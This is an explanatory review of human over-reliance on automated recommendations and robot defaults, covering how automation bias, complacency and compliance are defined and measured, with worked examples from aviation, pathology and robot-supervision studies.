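# Over-reliance on automated recommendations and default settings in human-robot interaction

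## What over-reliance is and how it is measured

Over-reliance on automation means acting on a machine's output when a reasonable check of the available evidence would have shown it to be wrong. Researchers have studied it for decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics. It matters for robots because they also make recommendations, give directions and ask people to move.

*Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2023) describes a control screen for robots that search places too dangerous for people. In one mode, the robot carries out its mission alone while a person watches the camera views and map, ready to take over if it strays. When the software detects a possible victim, the robot may ask that person to confirm the find. A person who presses "confirm" without looking at the image is over-relying on the software. If the image shows only a coat over a chair, a rescue team would be sent to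 the wrong room.

The robot's mark is a recommendation, meaning an output that proposes a judgement or action that a person is free to refuse. The person at the screen is an operator, someone responsible for supervising or directing a robot or automated system. A bystander is a member of the public who meets a robot without having chosen to use it, such as a pedestrian who shares the pavement with a delivery robot. A default is the option, setting or order that takes effect if the person changes nothing. The mark on the rescue screen is not a default, because nothing happens until the operator presses the button. It would become one if it were sent to the team after ten seconds unless the operator objected.

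### Trust, reliance and error

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. An operator can have either without the other. One operator may trust the victim detector highly and still look at every picture. Another may have little trust in it but confirm its marks anyway because the shift is short of staff. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) likewise note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much.

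Over-trust is the belief that a machine is more capable or safer than it is, and it may or may not lead to over-reliance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, separated misuse, in which people rely on automation inappropriately, from disuse, in which they reject what it can do. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, link misuse to too much trust and disuse to too little, but they add that nobody knows quite how far a disposition to trust turns into behaviour. Their own surveys could not have settled this, because the 938 participants watched short videos about facial recognition for policing or for payments and then rated their trust, without having to act on anything either system produced.

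Trust still matters. According to *Trust in automation*, it guides reliance when a machine is too complex for its users to understand fully, as most robots are. Researchers are therefore interested in trust calibration, which means bringing a person's trust into line with how reliable the machine is in the case at hand. But measuring over-reliance requires a record of what people did and whether the machine was right, which a trust questionnaire cannot provide.

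The operator who sends a team after a coat makes a commission error, which means following a wrong recommendation. If the robot instead drives past a dust-covered person without marking them, and the operator doesn't check the live camera view, where the person is visible, because no mark has appeared, that is an omission error. It means missing a problem because the system did not report it. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attribute both kinds of error to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself, which they explain in terms of attention. Complacency, a closely related idea, means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant.

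Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that an error counts as automation bias only if evidence against the automated cue was available. A pilot who follows a navigation instruction may show automation bias if the instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if nothing contradicts it. They also exclude errors by operators whose workload left no reasonable chance to verify anything.

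Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish a weak from a strong form of the bias. In the weak form, people do not consult available evidence, as when the rescue operator never looks at the picture. In the strong form, they are aware of contrary evidence but follow the machine anyway, as when the operator sees the coat, decides that the detector must be right, and confirms. Either form can lead to the same wrong button press, so they cannot be distinguished from a log of button presses. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because a larger picture might help the operator who never looked but would do little for the one who looked and deferred.

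### When a check is worth making

Pressing "confirm" without looking is not always a mistake. Checks take time, and some of them cost more than the errors they catch. Let *p* be the probability that the aid is wrong, *d* the probability that a check finds the error if there is one, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of a check. On average a check saves *p* × *d* × *L*, so it pays when

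*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

In this hypothetical example, *L* and *c* are measured in seconds of the rescue team's time. The detector is wrong on 2% of its marks (*p* = 0.02), and looking at the picture exposes four in five of those errors (*d* = 0.8). A wrong mark sends the team on a 500-second detour (*L* = 500), and looking takes 5 seconds (*c* = 5). The expected saving from looking is 0.02 × 0.8 × 500 = 8 seconds, which is more than the 5 seconds it takes, so the operator should look.

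If the detector were instead wrong on 0.5% of its marks, the expected saving would drop to 0.005 × 0.8 × 500 = 2 seconds, and an operator who inspected every picture would lose 3 seconds per mark. An operator who confirmed everything would let through about five mistakes in a thousand marks and have an acceptance rate (the share of recommendations a person accepts, right or wrong) of 100%. Because confirming everything is sensible on these numbers, a high acceptance rate cannot by itself prove over-reliance.

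The break-even error rate is *c* / (*d* × *L*), which in this example is 5/400, or 1.25%. It depends heavily on the stakes. If a wrong mark would keep the team from someone who is still alive, and *L* rises from 500 to 50,000, the break-even rate falls to one mark in 8,000, and it is hard to imagine a detector good enough to go unchecked. The rate also depends on the quality of the check. If smoke fills the picture and *d* falls to 0.2, checking even the 2% detector saves only 2 seconds on average, less than the 5 seconds the check takes.

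The inequality is crude because it ignores the time needed to repair an error, the risk that a check will lead the operator to reject a correct mark, and how long to look. In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper about the time that AI assistance saves, Lijo (2026) derives a version that includes repair time and the length of the check. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the time needed to find an error, if there is one, follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *k* minutes. Each minute of a short check therefore has about a 1/*k* chance of finding an existing error. Finding it saves the loss *L* minus the repair time *r*, so checking is worthwhile once *p* exceeds *k* / (*L* − *r*). With a mean search time of 5 minutes, a repair time of 10 minutes and a loss of 600 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%.

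The model also estimates the time lost by misjudging the aid. Consider a worker who believes the aid errs a tenth as often as it does, when the true error rate is well above the threshold and the search time is still 5 minutes. This worker appears to save about 12 minutes per task by checking for less time, but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. A worker who makes the opposite mistake, believing the aid is ten times worse than it is, loses only about 7 minutes. These results follow from the model's assumptions. Lijo tested one of them, that over-trust makes work faster and worse, and it held, but the reviewer in that experiment was an AI system, so the result is not direct evidence about people.

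In practice, the operator does not know *p* and has to estimate it, and a run of good experiences is weaker evidence than it feels. By the calculation Lijo uses, an operator who wants 95% confidence that the rescue detector errs on fewer than 1.25% of its marks needs to check about 240 marks without finding an error. Few rescue crews will ever have that many marks from one kind of building. A crew that stops checking after twenty correct marks may be right about the detector, but it does not yet have enough evidence to be confident.

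To some extent, people do weigh the benefit of checking an answer against the effort it takes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze on a screen with the help of a simulated AI. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned more money or when the AI's explanation took less effort to check. The researchers conclude that over-reliance is a strategic choice rather than an inevitable feature of human thinking. Solving a maze on a screen is very different from working in a collapsed building, and the money at stake was small. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that anyone who accepts a wrong answer was careless, since some participants may have correctly decided that checking was not worth the effort.

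Complacency raises the same problem, since "less often than warranted" needs a standard of what is warranted. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes one for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks and derives the monitoring pattern with the lowest penalty. That pattern is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas the inequality above depends partly on reliability. Two reasonable-looking models can therefore disagree about whether operators should check a very reliable machine less often. A judgment that an operator was complacent is only as sound as the model of ideal monitoring it relies on, and an operator who misses a failure may have monitored well and been unlucky.

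### Acceptance and discrimination

An operator's acceptance rate is not enough to prove either over-reliance or an improvement in judgement. Suppose a robot makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and the operator accepts them all. If a new warning label makes the operator uneasy enough to reject ten of them at random, the acceptance rate falls from 100% to 90%. On average, nine of the ten rejected recommendations are right and one is wrong, so the operator still accepts nine of the ten wrong recommendations.

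An over-reliant operator lacks discrimination, the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, whatever their acceptance rate. Measuring discrimination requires sorting decisions by both whether the machine was right and what the person did.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance: a good recommendation lost |
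| **Recommendation is wrong** | Error let through: over-reliance if a reasonable check would have exposed it | Correct rejection |

Vasconcelos and colleagues use much the same grid, but they count every accepted error as over-reliance. Most experiments do the same because it makes counting easy. As a result, their figures include some errors that no sensible person would have made the effort to catch.

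The grid gives the rates at which people accept correct output and catch incorrect output. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on lawyers' use of AI, uses these two rates to measure appropriate reliance. Three hypothetical operators, each given the same 100 recommendations, show why both are needed.

| Operator | Acceptance rate | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones caught | Mistakes in all |
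|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 10 |
| Rejects ten at random | 90% | 81 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 18 |
| Looks, then rejects ten | 90% | 88 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 4 |

The second and third operators have identical acceptance rates, but one makes more than four times as many mistakes as the other. The operator who accepts every recommendation does better than the one who rejects recommendations at random.

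Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, gives this a more exact form. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) applies it to recommender systems, and the method carries over easily. Treat a wrong recommendation as the signal that the operator has to detect. The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of right ones that the operator rejects. Sensitivity depends on the gap between the two. Response bias, a separate quantity, is the operator's general readiness to reject. One common index of sensitivity, for cases where *H* is at least as large as *F*, is

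*A′* = ½ + (*H* − *F*)(1 + *H* − *F*) / [4*H*(1 − *F*)].

*A′* equals 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The random sceptic has *H* = *F* = 0.1, so scores 0.5. The operator who looks has *H* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.022, which gives about 0.94. A warning label that only makes people reject more often would shift the bias without changing *A′*.

Many experiments still report measures that cannot show over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found that 8 of the 22 studies they reviewed reported how often people agreed with the AI, and 8 reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither measure alone accounts for whether the AI was right. The review excluded studies that used only measures like these, so they are presumably more common in the wider literature.

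Even the full grid cannot show whether an operator who accepts a correct mark relied on the robot or recognised the victim unaided. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 deal with this by having people decide once before they see the advice and once after. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance cannot be inferred from the second answer if the first already matched the advice. Over-reliance is clearest when a person abandons a correct first judgement for wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, calls this a negative consultation and recommends it as a measure because it excludes errors the person would have made alone.

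The stricter two-step method can classify the same event differently. Suppose the operator mistook the coat for a person before the robot marked it, and then confirmed the mark. The simple grid counts this as an accepted error, while the two-step method excludes it because the robot did not change the operator's judgment. But the two-step method may understate how much people rely on the machine in ordinary work, because it makes everybody think before they see the recommendation, which a busy operator would often not do. The samples are also narrow, with 20 of the 22 studies using novices and 7 using a simulated AI.

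Lee and See caution that reliance is often graded rather than all-or-nothing. For example, an operator may accept a robot's planned route but keep a thumb on the stop button, and a count of acceptances would record this as full reliance.

### Compliance and reactance

These measures are hard to apply to bystanders. A researcher cannot stop a pedestrian in a corridor before the robot speaks and ask for a first judgement about whether to step aside, but can compare people who receive the robot's cue with people who do not.

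Boos, Herzog and colleagues (2022), in *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, build on a definition that Vashitz and colleagues devised in 2009 for a system of clinical reminders. Write *A* for the needed action, *N* for a situation in which it is necessary, and *S* for the presence of the warning system. There is compliance when

*P*(*A* | *N* and *S*) > *P*(*A* | *N* and not *S*),

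that is, when people are more likely to do what is needed with the system than without it. If the inequality runs the other way, the result is reactance, resistance provoked by a request that people feel as a threat to their freedom to choose.

Measuring the effect of a robot's request requires a baseline, which is how many people would do the same thing without being asked. Suppose 85 of 100 people step aside when a robot says "please let me pass". If 70 of 100 step aside when the same robot approaches silently, the request accounts for only 15 of the 85. If 90 step aside for the silent robot, the request made people less likely to move.

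In research on warnings, "reliance" has a narrower meaning than the one used above. It means taking no action because no warning has come. Taking the action without a warning is called "spillover". Boos and colleagues leave both out of their framework, which covers only responses to a cue.

Between the cue and the response they place three steps. The person first has to perceive the cue, by hearing, seeing or otherwise sensing it. The person then has to understand it as the robot's designers meant it. Only then does the person choose an action, in line with the cue or against it. Boos and colleagues count an action as compliance or reactance only if the first two steps took place. A pedestrian in headphones who happens to drift out of the robot's path has acted in accordance with the cue without complying with it. The probability that someone perceives a cue, understands it and complies is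 the product

*P*(perceives) × *P*(understands, given perceiving) × *P*(complies, given both).

The paper's equation labels this product as the chance that a person complies given that they have perceived and understood, which is only the last factor. The product is actually the chance that the person perceives, understands and complies, and a reader using the framework should distinguish the two.

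Their worked example concerns a robot that tries to go first through a narrow passage. In a laboratory study, 97% of people perceived the cue, and all of those understood it. In a separate online survey, the share who would let the robot go first was 0.24 when its task was about as urgent as their own and 0.73 when its task was slightly more urgent. Multiplying these shares gives about 0.23 and 0.71 for the whole chain of perceiving the cue, understanding it and giving way. The example is an illustration and not a finding about corridors, because it joins two studies with different participants, and giving way meant waiting or walking further in the laboratory but not in the online survey. It also has no condition without a cue, so it cannot show how many people would have let the robot through anyway.

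The first two steps, perceiving the cue and understanding it, are very hard to recover from field observation. A camera or the robot's own sensors can record that a person moved, but not whether the person heard the beep or interpreted it as a request. Someone who stays put may have missed the cue, misread it or refused it, and these look the same on film. Boos and colleagues propose interviewing a sample of the people who met the robot and applying the resulting rates of perception and comprehension to everyone else. That helps, but memory is unreliable. They note that a person may walk round an obstacle and afterwards remember neither the obstacle nor the detour. Interviews would then count some people who had responded as unaware.

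As a shortcut for observational data, they suggest assuming that about half of people will act in accordance with a cue if they neither perceive nor understand it and it stirs no feeling in them. A marked departure from half would then point to compliance or reactance. This is hard to accept as a general rule. People walk round parked trolleys, which issue no cues, far more than half the time, so a baseline measured in the same corridor is more reliable than an assumed one.

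Separating the steps is useful because each problem calls for a different response. If people miss the cue, a second channel such as a light may help. If they misunderstand it, speech may work better than a beep. If they understand it and resent it, a louder beep is likely to make things worse, and the designers have to ask whether the robot should be making the request. Resentment may not show in behaviour, since an annoyed person can still step aside.

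Even a well-measured compliance rate shows only that a cue influenced people, not that they were wrong to follow it. Someone who lets a hospital robot pass because it is carrying blood may be acting out of courtesy or good sense. To call the same action over-reliance, a researcher would need to know that the robot's claim of urgency was false and that the bystander had a reasonable way of finding out.

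## Operators who accept wrong recommendations or miss what the system misses

Research on operators who follow bad advice began in aviation. In a flight simulator, researchers can make an automated aid fail on purpose and watch what the crew does.

### Engine fires and silent monitors

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones during a simulated engine shutdown. They concluded that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to read the aircraft's state from it instead of from the aircraft's own systems. Asking crews to perform the steps from memory also seemed to discourage information gathering, so the problem was not unique to automation.

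According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the automated checklist in the experiment wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of them did so although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. Only 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) gives the same percentages but says only that the crews shut down "an engine", which would be a less serious error if there was some reason to suspect that engine. Neither account gives the number of crews, so it is hard to judge whether the gap could be due to chance. With eight crews in each group, for example, the percentages would mean six crews and two, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

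Aviation Today also describes pilots who flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators could help confirm an engine fire. During the flight the alerting system displayed a false fire message, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Their answers make it difficult to defend the shutdown as a low-risk precaution, even though a 747 has four engines.

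Neither simulation shows how vigilant people would have been without an automated aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without an aid, using 80 students and a much simpler flight task. The students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the monitor could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

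Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives the detailed results. There were 100 events in a little over an hour. The monitor stayed silent on six of them, and on another six it recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted. On average, the students with the monitor missed 2.44 of the six silent events, or 41%. Students without a monitor missed only 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, or 65%. Of the 39 whose results Skitka analysed, one followed none of the wrong recommendations and nine followed all six. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided students' accuracy on the silent events at 65%, but the average number of misses implies 59%.)

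These students relied on the monitor too much even though they thought it was less accurate than it was. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its recommendations by a similar margin.

The NASA report shows that students with the monitor did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. The abstract of the 1999 article by Skitka and colleagues says that the unaided students out-performed the aided ones, which is true of the silent events but not of the task as a whole. Aided students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the monitor worked properly, about two fewer on the silent events, and about four fewer on the wrong recommendations. The monitor was therefore worth having unless the errors it caused were, on average, more than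 about 1.8 times as serious as the errors it prevented. They might well be in a real cockpit, but the students were working for course credit and faced no risk of a crash.

### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review offers the most influential explanation of these errors. It starts from the fact that operators usually have several things to do at once. Suppose the rescue operator from the previous section has to answer a radio and mark up a map while the robot searches for victims. Because the victim detector seems to work without help, the operator attends to the radio and the map, which need a person, and looks at the camera picture less often or less carefully.

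The detector is usually right, and each check the operator skips leaves more time for other work, so the habit of skipping grows stronger. When the detector eventually fails, the operator misses a victim it did not mark (an omission error) or confirms a coat it marked as a victim (a commission error). Both errors come from the same withdrawal of attention, which is why Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems. An operator who notices the failure will trust the detector less and start checking again, at least for a while.

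According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of the review, people show more bias when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only helps them analyse a situation, and when it gives no confidence level for each case. Workload, time limits, the perceived importance of events and the way an organisation assigns responsibility also affect how much bias people show.

Other researchers put more weight on what people believe about machines. Believing that a computer has better judgement than a person could lead someone to follow it even when they are paying full attention. Jovchevski and colleagues describe evidence from Skitka's group that helps to reconcile the two explanations. When all the contrary information was easy to see, a belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether people followed a wrong recommendation. The link was weak in a later study, and Skitka's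 group argued that attention and effort matter more when information is harder to obtain. This is plausible, because when looking takes no effort, belief explains a wrong answer better than carelessness does. On a rescue screen, moving the camera picture from a separate menu to the space beside the "confirm" button might therefore change why operators make errors as well as how many they make.

Automation bias also appears when people have only one task, which is a harder problem for the attention account. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found it among clinicians whose only task was to read electrocardiograms or look for cancer in scans. Competition between tasks cannot explain those errors, but the effort of checking might, because rereading a scan from scratch is demanding even without other work. In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues,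 people accepted fewer wrong answers when checking was easier, which also suggests that effort matters.

In the second experiment in Skitka's NASA report, 144 students did the flight task, either alone or in pairs, with a monitor that again failed silently six times and gave six wrong recommendations. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" displayed beside each recommendation made a detectable difference to either kind of error. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed fewer wrong recommendations, 2.59 of the six against 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many of the events the monitor failed to report. A forewarned person can check a recommendation when it appears, but can catch a silent failure only by looking at the gauges without being prompted.

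### Counting the checks

Dietrich Manzey's laboratory in Berlin found a way to record whether people look at the evidence before they accept an automated diagnosis. In its simulation, a participant supervises the life-support system of a space capsule, which controls variables such as oxygen, pressure and temperature. When something breaks, an alarm comes on and an automated aid displays a diagnosis. The system's readings are hidden, so to verify the diagnosis the participant has to click on a tank, flow meter or graph, which shows its reading for ten seconds. Most diagnoses take two to four readings to verify. Because each reading requires a click, the researchers can compare the readings a participant opened with those needed to verify the diagnosis.

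Comparing the readings an operator opens with those needed to verify a diagnosis measures complacency directly. Someone who opens only one of four necessary readings has not verified the diagnosis, even if it happens to be right. The measure assumes that a full check is always worth making, which is not true below the checking threshold.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises two earlier experiments that used this method. In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 75% in the other experiment, which came from the same laboratory in the same year. Because such similar experiments produced such different results, neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often people follow bad advice in general.

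The click records show that participants who followed the wrong diagnosis tended to accept the aid's diagnoses without verifying them properly. Only a minority of those who had opened all the necessary readings made the error. Manzey and colleagues conclude that most of these errors occurred because participants failed to check the readings, not because they decided to disregard them.

Participants who had never seen the aid fail, for instance during training, were more prone to accept its diagnoses without proper verification. Watching an aid go wrong can change the behaviour even of people who already know in principle, as Skitka's students did, that it is fallible. Manzey and colleagues followed people's trust and checking over time in a new experiment and found that a failure had a stronger effect than a run of good performance.

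In the same experiment, some people made commission errors because they had not opened enough readings, and some because they had discounted readings that contradicted the aid. Others seemed to have opened the contradictory reading without taking it in, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Clicks and eye movements alone cannot reveal this error, because they show that information reached the person's screen or eyes but not whether the person thought about it. An operator who expects to find a victim can look straight at the picture of a coat and see a victim.

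### Aids that recommend an action

An automated aid can describe a situation or also recommend a response. Manzey and colleagues review two experiments in which wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong descriptions. In one, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had pilots deal with ice in flight. One aid identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and another also recommended a response. Pilots made more correct decisions with either aid when it was accurate. When it was inaccurate, they did worse than pilots with no aid, mostly because they followed it despite what they could feel in the aircraft's movement. Performance dropped more with the aid that recommended a response.

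Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared four aids in a simulated military command task. One only organised information, while the other three supported the decision itself to different degrees. All four improved performance when their advice was accurate. When it was inaccurate, people made less accurate decisions than they did unaided, and accuracy fell most with an aid that recommended one best option.

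Manzey and colleagues did not find this pattern in their comparison, in which 56 engineering students used the life-support simulation. One aid gave only a diagnosis, a second added a list of actions, and a third carried out the actions once the participant confirmed them. Participants performed better on the main task with more automation, but they showed signs of complacency and automation bias to a similar extent with all three aids. Those who had used the most automated aid also had more trouble when they had to return to manual control.

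One possible reason for the disagreement is that even the simplest of the three Berlin aids gave a finished diagnosis. Once participants accepted it, the actions followed almost automatically, so listing them added little to over-rely on. Rovira's simplest aid left more of the thinking to the person. This does not explain the icing study, though, where both aids identified the type of ice. In all three experiments, an accurate aid helped, and an inaccurate one could leave people worse off than no aid. Whether it matters that an aid also recommends actions probably depends on how much of the judgement it has already supplied.

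### Time pressure and experience

Experiments disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more on a machine. The most detailed recent test comes from medicine, not robotics. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate in view. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The estimates came from a working AI system rather than a simulation, and they were highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

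The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. In about 7% of the aided estimates, however, an expert moved from the correct side of a clinically important threshold (25% tumour cells) to the wrong side after seeing an AI estimate that was also wrong. Other studies in medicine have found rates between 6% and 11%. These rates are not directly comparable with the 65% in Skitka's experiment because the denominators differ. Skitka counted only occasions when the aid was wrong, whereas the 7% is a share of all the aided estimates, including the many for which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If, for example, the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold for a quarter of the images, 7% of all estimates would be 28% of those in which it could have misled an expert.

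The 7% may also include errors that the AI did not cause. Estimates of tumour cells made by eye are known to be inconsistent, and an expert who looks at the same image twice, weeks apart, may give answers on different sides of 25% even without AI advice. The experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided, so it cannot show how often this happens.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent. It did make them worse, in that the wrong answers lay further from the truth. The reason seems to be that experts moved further towards the AI's estimate when they had less time. Researchers often measure such movement with the weight of advice,

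*ω* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*),

where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it completely. An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

Splitting the difference like this is often sensible, since the average of two independent estimates tends to be better than either alone. But if the true figure is 15%, the compromise moves the expert's estimate across the 25% threshold and makes a correct classification wrong. In the statistical model in *Stuck on Suggestions*, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. At least some of the errors that the study counts as automation bias could therefore come from a reasonable habit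 of averaging rather than blind trust in the machine.

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Jovchevski and colleagues report a similar result from a 2023 study of mammograms. Wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, but the less experienced were more likely to follow them. In aviation, though, a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

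These results are easier to reconcile if experience with a task and experience with a machine have different effects. A pathologist with fifteen years of practice can compare the AI's opinion with a well-founded one of their own, but may never have used that AI before. A pilot with fifteen years in automated cockpits has good judgement about flying and has also seen the automation work thousands of times. Under the attention account, experience with a machine should make people check its work less. No experiment described here separates the two kinds of experience, so this remains a hypothesis. It would be worth testing with robot operators, who may become familiar with a robot long before they become expert in rescue or inspection.

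### Supervising a struggling robot

The best direct evidence about expertise and robots concerns when people intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or AI, and five were experienced. Participants watched the robot's cameras and a map that grew as it moved, and could place a waypoint to redirect it if they thought it was in difficulty. They could intervene once per tunnel, which ended the run. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much of the tunnel the robot would explore after the intervention.

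The robot's movements up to that moment were identical for everyone, so differences in timing came from the participants. Novices intervened earliest. The experienced and intermediate groups waited until closer to the point at which the robot had been stuck for ten seconds, the researchers' benchmark for when help was needed. One experienced participant explained that the robot might have recovered on its own given more time. Waiting seems to have helped, or at least to have gone along with better decisions. After these two groups intervened, the robot explored more of the tunnels than it did alone. After novices intervened, it did not do detectably better than it did alone. Some novices and intermediates directed it into the narrow passage where it was about to get stuck.

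The experienced operators therefore relied on the robot for longer than the novices did and got better results. If expertise simply made people more sceptical, one would expect the opposite. Expertise seems to have helped the experienced operators tell a pausing robot from a stuck one. In the previous section's terms, the novices had poor discrimination and erred towards under-reliance.

One tunnel produced something closer to an omission error. The robot never became obviously stuck there, but late in the run it reached a junction and chose a long passage it had already explored over a short one it had not. Nothing on the screen indicated a problem, and only a few participants recognised and corrected the mistake. On average, the robot explored more of this tunnel when left alone than when people intervened. The other participants were not necessarily complacent, because each person could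 intervene only once, and anyone who had already done so over a minor hesitation was no longer there to see the robot take the wrong turning.

Most participants, especially novices, said afterwards that they would prefer the robot to ask for help when it needed it. But a robot can only ask for help with problems that it detects, and at the junction it detected none because it classed its behaviour as normal exploration. An operator who gets used to waiting for requests can miss such problems, as Skitka's students did when their monitor stayed silent.

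Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their skill. On a ten-point scale, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 on average and experienced operators at 6.8, while the intermediate group averaged 4.2. Eight of the 27 participants did not provide usable ratings, so each average is based on five to seven people.

The other results need similar caution because the study had only five experienced operators and its statistical analysis treats the 108 runs as if they came from 108 different people. Each person contributed four runs, so the differences between the groups look more certain than they are. Jiang and colleagues cite two other studies that offer some support. In a 2013 study, novices likewise told robots to stop more often than experts did. In a comparison of human-supervised and fully autonomous robots in 16 real-world search-and-rescue missions, expert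 operators helped in difficult terrain but sometimes intervened when it was unnecessary or harmful.

Jiang's participants had one robot to watch and nothing else to do, so the experiment did not include the competing demands that are central to the attention account. Supervising several robots would create those demands. An operator who looks at four robots in turn for 30 seconds each could leave a stranded one unnoticed for a minute and a half, and checking one more carefully would mean neglecting the others for longer. Operators would then be less likely to intervene too early, as the novices did in the tunnels, and more likely to miss failures.

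### Rare failures and reasonable reliance

A limitation of all these experiments is that the machine fails much more often than a real one would, because researchers have only an hour or two to observe how people respond to failures. Skitka's monitor was silent or wrong on 12 events out of 100, a failure rate no airline would accept in an alerting system.

Real operators will meet fewer failures than the participants did, so the laboratory figures overstate how many errors operators are likely to make in a day's work. But the figures may understate the chance that an operator misses any particular failure. The Berlin experiments suggest that seeing an aid fail recently gives people a strong push to keep checking it, and an operator whose robot has worked perfectly for six months has had no such reminder.

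Skitka's figures can be used to estimate how reasonable it is to rely on a very good machine. Suppose the monitor had failed only twice in 100 events, once by staying silent and once by making a wrong recommendation, and the students had otherwise behaved as they did. The monitor would then have prevented about 12 errors and caused about one, so the students would have been better off without it only if the errors it caused were more than about 12 times as serious as those it prevented. With failures so rare, the students might have stopped checking altogether. Even if every one of them had missed the silent event and followed the wrong recommendation, the ratio would still be about six.

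That is a strong argument for having the monitor, but not for obeying it unchecked. The students could have kept the monitor and also glanced at the gauges, which were on the same screen and which they knew were accurate. Whether a glance was worthwhile depends on the checking threshold, not on whether the monitor was better than having no monitor.

Accidents outside the laboratory show how high the stakes can be, but not how often operators over-rely on automation. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing Cummings (2004), describe how US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 Iraq War, killing three aircrew. The operators acted on the system's automatic classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had seen that some of its displays were incorrect. If they had time to act on that knowledge, this was automation bias in its strong form.

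When operators have no time to check a recommendation, their errors come from the lack of time, not from poor judgement. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss reports that Israeli analysts in the Gaza war sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target proposed by an AI system. They argue that if this pace ruled out any real check, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system and not from automation bias.

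## Default settings, ranked lists and plans that go ahead unless someone objects

A default takes effect without any action, so an operator can end up with one without looking at the screen or knowing there was a choice. The pilots who shut down the wrong engine, by contrast, had to act to follow the machine's advice.

An unchanged default is harder to interpret than an accepted recommendation. Suppose a hospital buys a delivery robot with a factory-set top speed of one metre per second, and a year later it still runs at that speed. The robot's log would look the same whether the ward manager had tried other speeds and decided this one was best, did not care about the speed, or had never found the menu for changing it.

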